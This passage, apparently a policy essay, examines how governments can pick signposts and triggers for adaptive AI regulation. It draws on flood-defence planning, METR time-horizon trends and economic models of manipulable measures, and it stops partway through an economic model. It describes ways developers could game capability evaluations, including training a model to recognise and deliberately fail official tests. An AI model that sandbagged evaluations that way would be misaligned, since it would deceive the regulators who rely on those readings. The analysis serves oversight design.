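# Choosing signposts for adaptive AI policy that developers cannot easily game

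## Signposts in assumption-based planning

An adaptive policy sets out in advance how it will change as the world changes. Its designers choose which observations to watch, called signposts, and set the values, called triggers, at which a specified change follows. Planners have used this approach for armies, oil investments and flood defences. In AI policy, it responds to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

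A government might be considering a costly rule, such as requiring independent examiners to test every new AI model before release, but prefer to wait until some model reaches a dangerous ability. However, the company that trains the model runs most of the tests, sees the results first, and would bear much of the rule's cost.

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic circulated a draft US bill on when the government could block an AI model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the model would have to pose an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Whatever the threshold, someone has to determine whether a model exceeds it, and much of the evidence is on the developer's own computers. As of early December, no US federal law required developers to check. The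 Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, cites that gap as its reason for proposing the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a template bill that would require independent testing before AI models are used.

### What the developer can see

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The second stage, post-training, refines the model, in large part through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it doesn't. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP)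 used in both stages. For years most progress came from larger pretraining runs. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of it has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when people use them.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. Its result depends partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability with tools, prompts, further training or repeated tries. Even a careful evaluation may poorly predict what happens outside the test.

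A developer can either run a model on its own computers and give customers access through an interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Running the model itself lets the developer filter requests and watch for misuse. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the model, and users can more easily remove the safeguards. Before either kind of release, the developer may use the model internally, and outsiders know especially little about that period.

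### The five steps

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) described a method they had developed at RAND, an American research institute, for the US Army. The Cold War had just ended, and basing a plan on one most likely future no longer looked safe. They instead started with an existing plan and asked what its makers had taken for granted.

The planner first lists the plan's assumptions and picks out the important ones. In this method, an assumption is important only if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. For example, Army planners assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army spent heavily on preparing to do so, but the assumption was not important in this sense, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone. The planners also assumed,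 without writing it down, that American long-range weapons would be effective. That assumption was important, because the whole concept was at risk if it was wrong. *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's 2002 book, replaced "important" with "load-bearing", which conveys the idea better.

The next step is to identify which assumptions are vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning horizon would make it fail. Planners consider what could happen, because people who try to predict what will happen tend to narrow the possibilities to their own best guess. To counter this, the RAND team asked 16 analysts and officers to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before describing the Army that was needed. The team drew its list of possible changes from these questions.

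The remaining steps produce signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is any event or threshold that "clearly indicates" a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. A shaping action is something the organisation does now to keep the assumption from failing, or to make it fail if failure would be welcome. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway. Dewar explains the difference with the example of planning a Friday dinner on a restaurant patio. The weather forecast is a signpost. Phoning ahead to reserve the table is a shaping action, and so is taking an unreliable car to the garage. Asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow their car on Friday is a hedging action.

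### Unambiguous and genuine

The hardest part of the definition of a signpost to meet is the word "clearly". Dewar and colleagues took it to mean that the indication must at least be unambiguous and genuine.

Two examples from assumption-based planning show that a signpost can be genuine without being unambiguous, or the reverse. In one imagined future, the United Nations has replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and an obvious sign would be the UN intervening in a conflict. Nobody would have a reason to fake an intervention, so the sign is genuine. But one intervention proves little, and in the example even seven in a row would not settle the matter. Planners would have to treat each one as corroborating evidence and use judgement about the total. In another future, rivals have acquired the means to defeat American precision weapons, and the signs are technology demonstrations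 and the fielding of new systems. These are fairly unambiguous, and they even suggest a schedule because the time from demonstration to fielding is roughly known. But a rival can mislead planners by staging a demonstration or hiding one.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) calls misrepresentation "a serious concern" and gives the examples of an enemy sending false messages, a bank robber with an unloaded gun and a buyer who insists that an offer is final. It says that signposts that are hard to misrepresent are preferable but not always available. It also advises planners to decide who should do the monitoring, because their own organisation is often the wrong one.

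They expected avoiding ambiguity to be the harder of the two conditions. I am less sure that holds for AI if the company being monitored also does the measuring. A test score is a precise number, but the developer produces it. A death or a cyberattack is much harder to fake, but people can argue for months about whether AI caused it. Choosing signposts for AI is therefore largely a trade-off between clarity and resistance to faking.

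### Triggers, forecasts and targets

The 1993 definition of a signpost ("an event or threshold") does not distinguish between the thing watched and the level that matters. Later planners separated them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) defines signposts as the information to monitor and triggers as the critical levels or events at which prepared actions begin. In one illustration, climate change might worsen wind conditions at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and reduce the usable capacity of its runways. The airport draws up plans for a sixth runway but builds it only if wind conditions (the signpost) deteriorate by a stated amount (the trigger).

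A forecast is a belief about what a signpost will show, and it can change while the world stays the same. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 practised forecasters and 47 biosecurity and virology experts to predict the result of a laboratory trial before it was known. Their answers could help a government decide how much to prepare, but only the trial itself could serve as a signpost.

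A trigger becomes a target whenever crossing it would burden someone, because that party then has a reason to keep the measured value on the side that avoids the burden.

### One AI assumption through the five steps

Suppose the government in the opening case leaves testing voluntary for now. Its plan assumes that no widely available model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. This assumption is load-bearing, because its failure would be the reason to bring in the mandatory rule. The plan also assumes, less visibly, that novices are the people to watch, which there is some reason to doubt. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development. Signposts for novices alone would miss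 help to trained people, and in this case the developer was also the first to see the evidence.

The main assumption is vulnerable over a two-year horizon. A developer could release a more capable model, or publish the weights of an existing one, which would let users remove its safeguards. Novices could also get better at asking for help.

The candidate signposts give conflicting results. The cheapest is a written test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear what this score meant for a novice working in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested people instead of models alone, on computer-based problems that took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate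 than novices with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had AI models with the safety filters off. In that group 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone. This is at most weak support for the assumption, because only nine people finished and the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

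A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), weakens the reassurance further. It re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one task. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. Part of what had looked like a lack of hands-on skill was bad advice from the models, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The assumption was probably sound for the models of mid-2025 but looks considerably shakier for those of late 2026. A new laboratory trial would test whether it still holds.

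Dewar and colleagues allowed for signposts that planners start to monitor only after another signpost has been reached, which suits this case. A high score on a written test could commit the government to paying for a laboratory trial, and a trial result specified in advance could then bring the rule into force. Whether that result would come early enough depends on the lead time, which is how long the government needs to decide and act.

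Shaping actions are meant to keep the assumption true. Developers already take some. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The government could also discourage developers from publishing the weights of models that do well on the biology tests. To choose hedging actions, it would imagine that the assumption had failed and work out what it would wish it had done beforehand. It could draft the rule now, hire and train the examiners, and strengthen its capacity to respond to an outbreak. These steps would not make a failure less likely, but they would help the government respond faster if one occurred.

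### Four forms of gaming

A signpost usually stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, separate the quantity a planner cares about from the estimate the planner gets. For a river, the quantity might be the size of a one-in-ten-year flood, and the estimate a statistic from 30 years of flow records. The two can differ through noise or bias. When a signpost tracks a company, they can also differ because the company has influenced the estimate. Gaming means changing what a signpost shows without changing the danger it stands for. It takes four forms, which need different defences.

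Giving false data is the simplest way to game a signpost. A developer reports a score its model did not get, or denies an incident that happened. A true record exists somewhere, and an inspector with access to it can check the developer's claim against it.

Developers can game a signpost through timing even when every number they report is accurate. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets their specifications, so each result applies to one version on one date. A company could submit a result from an early version and then continue training. If the trigger depends on public release, the company could also use a powerful model internally for months without activating the trigger.

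Selection means choosing which true results count. For example, a company that wanted a low reading from the laboratory trial could cite the completion rates, while a critic could cite the 21 steps out of 22. Hong and colleagues could not make that choice themselves because they had registered their main outcome in advance. A developer that picks its own test, model version and level of elicitation has no such constraint.

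Developers can avoid a rule by redesigning the activity it covers. If the rule applies above a certain amount of training compute, they can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) or shift computation from training to the time of use. Both methods lower the training compute figure but may not reduce the model's ability. Companies also use them to save money or improve performance, so an inspector may find accurate records, an openly described method and no evidence of intent to avoid the rule.

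## How early a signpost must warn

A signpost that nobody can fake is still of little use if it warns only after the damage is done. Planners of flood defences have studied this problem in detail because large works can take 20 to 30 years to put in place. Most of their method also applies to AI policy, although both the danger and the response move much faster there.

### Reasoning back from the tipping point

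*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how to add signposts to a planning method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. A pathway is a sequence of actions. For example, the Netherlands might strengthen its dikes now and later change how the Rhine's water divides between its branches if river flows grow enough to require it.

The method assumes that every action will eventually stop meeting its objective. An action reaches its adaptation tipping point when conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets its objective. The date is uncertain because it depends on how fast conditions change.

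Planners then count back from the tipping point by the lead time of the next action to find the decision node, the latest moment at which officials can choose that action and still have it working when they need it. If they decide later, the plan fails for a while. The warning should therefore come before the decision node. It comes when a signpost reaches its signal value, also called a trigger.

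An action needs less lead time when part of the work is already in place. In an example from Haasnoot and colleagues, the decision node for one action lies very close to the tipping point because that action builds on the one before it. Hedging actions, such as drafting a rule in advance, shorten the lead time in the same way.

### The Dutch Signal Group

The Delta Programme is the Dutch national programme for protecting the country from floods and securing its fresh water. It set up a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy to report when outside developments call for a change in the plan. The programme designs its monitoring in five steps:

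1. List the plan's key decisions, tipping points and critical assumptions. One assumption is that the Rhine can bring at most 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the country, because at higher flows it would flood upstream in Germany.
2. List the developments that could bring on a decision or break an assumption.
3. Choose signposts for those developments.
4. Test whether each signpost would give a timely and reliable signal.
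5. Select a combination that will also convince the people who have to act.

Sea level shows why the fourth step matters. The Dutch programme follows projections for its own coast, but for early detection it added the measured global average. The global average is less directly relevant to Dutch dikes, but its trend stands out more clearly from ordinary variation, so it should show a change sooner. The programme made a similar choice for its storm surge barriers. Closures are a natural signpost, but alarms for a possible closure happen more often, so a change in the frequency of alarms should be visible earlier.

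Haasnoot and colleagues also tested several signposts statistically on simulated weather records that assumed 4°C of warming by 2100. In half of the records, a trend in the yearly rainfall deficit became statistically significant between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in average summer river flow became significant between 2035 and 2045. Under the same climate scenario, the choice of signpost alone moved the warning by about a decade.

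This is better evidence about design than about performance, because the programme had not yet applied the full system when Haasnoot and colleagues wrote. It had mostly not set numerical triggers and instead treated the appearance of a trend as the signal. An early warning about faster sea-level rise had led to more research but not to earlier construction. Some of the people consulted also doubted that the system added much, since the programme already reviewed its plans every six years.

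### Signposts of causes and signposts of performance

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts by their place in the chain from cause to effect. Environment signposts track outside conditions that put the plan at risk, such as sea level, rainfall or a new technology. Performance signposts track whether the plan still meets its objectives, for example through flood damage. Flood damage is noisy and slow to show a trend because it depends on many things besides the climate, including how much people have built behind the dike. But it is more persuasive than an environment signpost because officials are responsible for preventing damage.

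In AI policy, capability evaluation results are mostly environment signposts, and harm from AI in use is a performance signpost. A laboratory trial can test the assumption that AI gives novices little help with biological weapons, and can show a change before anyone is hurt. An attack would persuade legislatures, but it would come too late even if it were reported immediately. The early evidence therefore comes from the signposts that developers can influence most easily. The Dutch are in a better position because they can get earlier warning by tracking sea level instead of flood damage, and they lose only some relevance by doing so.

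### What the planners ask of a signpost

Haasnoot and colleagues judge signposts by five criteria. A signpost must be measurable. It must be timely, giving enough warning to prepare and carry out the response. It must be reliable, with a small chance of a false alarm (a signal without the danger) or a missed alarm (the danger without a signal). It must be convincing, which depends on sound science and on whether users trust the source. It must also have "institutional connectivity", meaning it fits how the responsible bodies make decisions. Even an accurate signal fails this last criterion if it is addressed to no one in particular.

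Raso and colleagues use information theory to propose four criteria for choosing signposts. Two apply to each signpost. Relevance is how closely the quantity behind the signpost follows the uncertainty that matters, and observability is how accurately (with little systematic error) and precisely (with little random noise) the available data reveal that quantity. The other two apply to the whole set, which should cover every uncertainty that could make the policy fail (completeness) with as few signposts as possible (parsimony).

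They tested these criteria on the Niger River at Niamey, the capital of Niger. They imagined that planners had adopted an adaptive flood policy in 1985, and they ran that policy on the real river data up to 2013. The levees could hold 2,000 cubic metres a second, and the planners would accept a flood less than once in 25 years on average. If the risk rose above that, the city would build higher levees.

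In their model, each year's highest flow follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for extreme values. Its location μ is close to the most typical yearly peak, and its scale σ measures how much the peaks vary. For a 1-in-25-year flood, their formula implies that the levees are adequate as long as μ + 3.2σ stays below 2,000. Either a higher typical peak or more variation could make the policy fail.

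The first signpost was the average of the yearly peaks over the past 15 years. In the model it equals μ + 0.58σ, so it follows the typical peak well but barely responds to variation. The second was the highest flow of the past 25 years, which reflects both μ and σ but is much noisier because it depends on one extreme event. By the criteria, the average was easier to observe, while the maximum was more relevant and formed a complete monitoring system by itself.

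With the real data, the average began to rise in 1997 and passed the highest of its possible trigger values in 2012. The maximum stayed below all of its trigger values until 2010 and had clearly passed them by 2012. Raso and colleagues call the average an early warning and the maximum a confirmation, but both signposts gave a firm signal in the same year, so the average had a smaller advantage than those names suggest. It had visibly drifted upward for 15 years by then, which would have helped only a city that had decided beforehand to start preparing in response to such a drift.

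Neither list of criteria includes resistance to manipulation. Haasnoot and colleagues come closest when they ask that users trust the source, but they worry that officials might not believe an honest measurement. The omission does no harm for rivers and seas. Nobody upstream profits from a low reading on the river gauge at Niamey, for example, and random errors fall on both sides of the true value, so a longer record reduces their effect. But a company that gains from staying below a trigger has a reason to err only on the low side, especially when the true value is close to the trigger. Collecting more readings from the same company doesn't remove this error.

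### The timing rule

The idea of the decision node implies that a trigger must be set below the danger level by the amount the measured quantity is expected to grow before a response takes effect. That growth occurs over a period D, the sum of three delays: the lag before a change in the world appears in the signpost, the time officials need to decide, and the time they need to put the decision into effect.

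If the quantity grows by a steady amount g each month, the trigger belongs at the danger level minus g × D. Many measures of AI grow exponentially, which makes the gap a ratio. With a doubling time T, the quantity doubles D/T times during the delay, so

trigger = danger level × 2^(−D/T).

Suppose a result takes two months to reach the government, the decision takes four and implementation takes another six, so D is 12 months. If the quantity doubles every four months, it will double three times before the rule takes effect, so the trigger should be set at one eighth of the danger level. A trigger set at half the danger level would leave only four months, even though it would look cautious. With a review every six years, which some in the Delta Programme thought sufficient, the quantity would double 18 times between reviews.

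The best-known measure with a doubling time of this kind is the 50% time horizon, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Human experts attempt a set of mostly software tasks so that METR can estimate how long each takes a person. METR then runs an AI model on the tasks and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty in human hours, not how long the AI works.

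One reanalysis of the data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. The table applies the timing rule to that range.

| Doubling time | Trigger for a 6-month delay | Trigger for a 12-month delay | Trigger for an 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 months | 32% of danger level | 11% | 3% |
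| 4.3 months | 38% | 14% | 5% |
| 5.1 months | 44% | 20% | 9% |

At the central estimate and a 12-month delay, the trigger should be about 14% of the danger level. The length of the delay matters more than the uncertainty about the doubling time. Cutting the delay to six months raises the trigger to 38%, while varying the doubling time across its interval only moves the trigger between 11% and 20%. Drafting rules in advance may therefore help a government more than a more exact estimate of the trend.

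The interval is probably too narrow, because the reanalysis treated the human completion times as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, dropped that assumption and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. They would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the spread between people. METR (2026) reports that the choice of tasks also makes the horizons uncertain, often by a factor of two either way, because only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

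A trigger is reached when a measurement hits a set level, so an error in the measurement changes how early the warning comes. If the level doubles every 4.3 months, a reading that is too low by a factor of 2.3 shortens the warning by about five months. To protect against an error of that size, a government with a 12-month delay would have to lower its trigger from one seventh of the danger level to about one sixteenth.

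Measurements also have to be reliable at the trigger level. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If the trigger is set at one seventh of the danger level, a 16-hour trigger corresponds to a danger level of about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks. A government worried about AI that could complete a three-month project would have needed a trigger above 16 hours, outside the reliable range. Longer tasks would help, but the problem remains. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

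Detection also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, can publish the result well after that, and does not test every model. In May, it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. A government that relied on this series would need to increase D by the wait for a result, or pay for faster coverage.

The rule also assumes that growth continues at the same pace during the delay, but it may speed up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up. The measured trend may already include some of this. But if the 4.3-month doubling time halved as soon as the trigger fired, a 12-month delay would contain 5.6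 doublings, and the trigger would need to have been set at about one forty-eighth of the danger level.

There is also evidence that benchmark trends exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on real tasks inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google, and OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026. If these figures are right, a trigger at one seventh would fire much too early. The comparison doesn't refute the timing rule, but it means the danger level, the trigger and the doubling time must all refer to the same measure. If a government defines the danger in terms of real research projects, it cannot take the growth rate from a benchmark.

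### False and missed alarms

Lowering the trigger gives earlier warning but causes more false alarms. If the trigger is set at one seventh of the danger level, a company that objects to the rule can truthfully say that the danger doesn't exist yet. Growth may slow before the danger arrives, or the ability may turn out to be harmless in practice.

How readily a government should act on an early signal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability, given the signal, that the danger will arrive before a later response could be ready. Acting is worthwhile when p times the harm from being late exceeds (1 − p) times the harm from acting needlessly. If being late does nine times as much harm, the government should act once p passes 10%. Up to nine in ten of its actions would then prove unnecessary even though the decisions were sound, and it might find that record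 hard to defend in public.

Haasnoot and colleagues ease the problem by requiring a stronger signal for a larger response. They suggest calling a trend strong if a result like it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, moderate between 5% and 15%, and weak between 15% and 25%. A weak signal can justify research and preparation, while an expensive and lasting investment normally needs a strong one. They allow an exception where the work takes decades and the risk of harm has become too great. For AI, a low trigger could start the preparations and a higher one could bring the rule into force. The preparations shorten the remaining lead time, so the second trigger can be higher.

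Sometimes no trigger can warn early enough. If the timing rule puts the trigger below the present reading, the decision node has already passed, and waiting for a signal means accepting a period without protection. Haasnoot and colleagues recognise such cases among flood works with long lead times and severe consequences, and conclude that officials may have to decide before any signal appears.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

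A government could reduce its delay by regulating only the few companies with the most capable closed models, whose weights are not public. Such a rule would protect people only until somebody published the weights of an equally capable model, so the protection would last roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured that lag on an index of general capability. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, but only because 29 more days had passed. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for a rule on closed models, because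 it counts the days between the first closed model with a given score and the first freely downloadable equivalent.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. A US law that also restricted publishing weights could have stopped Ergo but not Kimi, which had already passed Ergo's score.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the ability being measured. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months on its own general index since January 2026. The lag is longer on cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The lag also varies with the type of test.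 *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them to tests they can see, in which case the public figures understate the lag.

Even the longest of these estimates is shorter than the 12-month delay in the worked example. If a government waited until a closed model reached the danger level and then took a year to act, open-weight models would probably have the same ability two to ten months before the rule took effect. Closed models can still serve as an early signpost for open ones. If the danger begins only when the weights are public, the government can subtract the lag from the delay D in the timing rule. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a two-month lag puts the trigger for closed models at one fifth of the danger level,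 and a lag of six and a half months puts it at about two fifths.

Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. A government that saw results from internal models would get that extra warning time too, but it would have to rely on developers to report them.

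## Economic models of measures that can be manipulated

The timing rule assumes that no one has manipulated the readings. Economists have modelled how far a company will go to change a reading that a costly rule depends on, and how a government can respond.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once policymakers try to steer the economy by it. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem earlier and independently. Campbell's version, which is closer to a regulator's situation, is that the more a decision depends on a social indicator, the more people will try to corrupt the indicator and the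 more it will distort the activity it tracks.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. Each has a counterpart in AI policy.

In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its noise. Suppose a regulator exempts models that score below a line on a biology test. Some of them are weak at biology, and others scored low by chance. If noise and true ability vary equally across models, a model that scores 20 points below average is typically only 10 points below average in ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this variant as the easiest to beat because a statistician can correct for it, but the correction depends on knowing how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when very large errors are common enough, pushing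 the measure further can worsen results on the true goal.

In the *extremal* case, a relationship that held in the observed range can break outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A time-horizon trigger set above METR's 16-hour limit would have the same weakness.

In the causal case, the regulator's own action breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. Suppose models that answer few questions about pathogens mostly lack the knowledge. If the government then orders all developers to train their models to refuse such questions, scores fall everywhere, and a low score no longer shows that a model lacks the knowledge.

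In the adversarial case, another party with different aims manipulates the measure. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An AI developer could train its model to do badly on anything that resembles the official test.

Only adversarial Goodhart requires someone who wants to mislead. The other three kinds can occur even when a developer is honest, so inspecting its records would not reveal them. Detecting them requires checking the measure against fresh evidence, such as a new laboratory trial.

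### The manipulation margin

A simple model shows how much adversarial pressure a trigger can take. A rule applies to any developer whose measured capability reaches the trigger T. A developer with true level x gains B by staying below T, where B is everything the rule would cost it, including delay. Lowering the reading costs k per unit, so the developer hides if

k(x − T) < B.

Any developer with a true level up to T + B/k escapes the rule. B/k is the manipulation margin. If T = 100, B = 10 and k = 1, the margin is 10, and developers with true levels up to 110 escape the rule.

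If the danger begins at 100, the government can move the trigger to 90. A developer at 101 would have to pay 11 to save 10, so it accepts the rule. A developer at 99 pays 9 to save 10, so it still manipulates its reading. The government therefore catches every developer above 100 and none below, although it gets false readings from those between 90 and 100. These developers pose no danger but waste money on manipulation. If their true levels are spread evenly between 90 and 100, they spend 5 each on average, half of what the rule would have cost them.

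This adjustment applies in addition to the timing rule. With the 12-month delay and four-month doubling time used earlier, a danger level of 800 gives a trigger of 100, and a manipulation margin of 10 lowers it to 90.

Moving the trigger requires no new powers. Raising k or lowering B shrinks the margin itself. Raising k to 2, for instance by giving inspectors access to raw test records, cuts the margin to 5, and so does halving B. A government can lower B by attaching a milder consequence to the trigger, such as an independent test instead of a ban on release.

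The government can also replace the single step with a burden that rises gradually. Suppose the burden rises by 0.5 for each unit of the reading, from 0 at 90 to the full 10 at 110. A developer that lowers its reading by one unit loses 1 by doing so but reduces its burden by only 0.5, so no developer manipulates its reading and the government sees true readings. But the rule distinguishes less sharply between harmless and dangerous developers. A harmless developer at 98 bears a burden of 4, while a dangerous one at 102 bears only 6.

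### Unknown benefits and uneven costs

The government has to know B and k to put the trigger in the right place, but it will usually have only a rough idea of either. A company in a close race with a rival loses more from a month's delay than one with a comfortable lead. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, list what can go into k: expected fines, damage to reputation, technical expense, the discomfort of lying, and the burden of changing one's behavior. Outsiders cannot observe most of these.

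If B lies between 5 and 20 and k between 0.5 and 2, the margin could be anywhere from 2.5 to 40. To be sure of catching every developer whose true level is above 100, the government would need to set the trigger at 60. A developer with a margin of 2.5 would then fall under the rule at a true level of about 63, far below the dangerous level of 100. The government's uncertainty about B and k therefore causes false alarms, mostly for developers that find cheating expensive.

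The assumption of a constant cost per unit matters just as much. If each further unit costs more than the one before, halving B shrinks the margin by less than the simple model predicts. If the cost grows as the square of the distance, a margin of 10 falls to about 7 instead of 5.

The government does worse in the opposite case, where the cost of lying levels off and a large lie costs little more than a medium one. Perez-Richet and Skreta illustrate their results with a cost of γd/(1 + d) for shifting a result by a distance d, against a benefit of 1. The margin is 3.3 at γ = 1.3, 5 at γ = 1.2, and 10 at γ = 1.1. At γ = 1, a company gains by hiding at any distance, so no position of the trigger can stop it.

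Gaming AI tests probably involves both kinds of cost. Reporting the most favourable of several honest runs takes almost no effort, but it moves the result only a little, and moving it further gets harder. Training a model to recognise a test and fail it takes work and requires several employees to stay silent. After that, hiding a large ability may be no harder than hiding a small one. Lowering the trigger helps against the first tactic but hardly at all against the second, which calls for detection. The best data on whether real companies behave as though they have a stable margin come from banks.

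### Tests that allow for falsification

Perez-Richet and Skreta's main result, derived in a more general model, is also that the official line should be set away from the true one. In their model, a designer chooses a test whose outcome determines whether an agent gets approval. The agent always wants approval and can covertly falsify the test's inputs at a cost. Their leading example is vehicle emissions, where manufacturers installed "defeat devices" that cleaned up the exhaust only during tests.

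They find that the best test sets a stricter standard than the one the designer cares about and lets acceptable cases falsify their results to meet it. They call this productive falsification, because it raises the approval rate for acceptable cases but not for unacceptable ones. If the test instead approved every acceptable case directly, some unacceptable cases would falsify their results and be approved too. When falsification is expensive enough, the designer makes no mistakes, as with the trigger of 90.

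When falsification is cheaper, a fixed trigger may not work at any level. Suppose readings cannot go below zero and k is only 0.08. A developer at 100 can reach zero for 8 and save 10, so even a trigger at zero fails, and every developer up to 125 escapes. The best test then uses a lottery. A reading of zero guarantees exemption, and the chance of exemption falls steadily as the reading rises, to 20% at 100 and nothing at 125. A dangerous developer at 110 has a 12% chance if it submits its true reading. That chance is worth 1.2, the same amount it would have left after paying 8.8 to reach zero, so it has no reason to cheat. The lottery cuts the escape rate of dangerous developers from 100% to at most 20%. Harmless developers still pay to reach zero, and one at 90 spends 7.2 to do it.

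When falsification costs are lower still, the best test must also reject some acceptable cases. When falsification costs nothing, no test conveys any information, and the designer can act only on prior beliefs. The designer can then get useful results only by observing how much an agent falsified. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that this kind of detection is most valuable when falsification costs are low.

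Harmless developers can also benefit from a test that is harder to cheat. Raising k from 1 to 2 lets the government raise the trigger from 90 to 95, which halves the number of harmless developers that have to spend money on looking safer.

This design is weak because it depends on acceptable companies cheating. With the trigger at 90, a developer at 95 that reports its true level falls under the rule, while one at the same level that underreports does not. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) notes that rules that give nobody a reason to falsify spare agents the burden of doing so and level the playing field. A government could hardly defend a law that worked only because safe companies lied to it. It could keep the low trigger and let companies between 90 and 100 pay for an independent examination that might clear them, which would still cost them money but would produce evidence.

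### Giving company data less weight

A trigger produces a yes-or-no decision. Regulators also make decisions of degree, such as how closely to supervise a company, where they can choose how strongly to respond to a reading. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out the best response when people manipulate the data.

In their model the designer wants to match a decision y to an agent's true characteristic η, but sees only a reading x. The designer sets y = βx + β₀, where β is the weight on the reading. The agent shifts the reading by an amount proportional to β and to its own gaming ability γ, so that

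x = η + mβγ,

where m stands for how manipulable the reading is or how high the stakes are. The more the decision depends on the reading, the more the agent shifts it. Frankel and Kartik have in mind websites that push themselves up a search ranking. A developer that pushes a capability reading down is the same case with the signs reversed.

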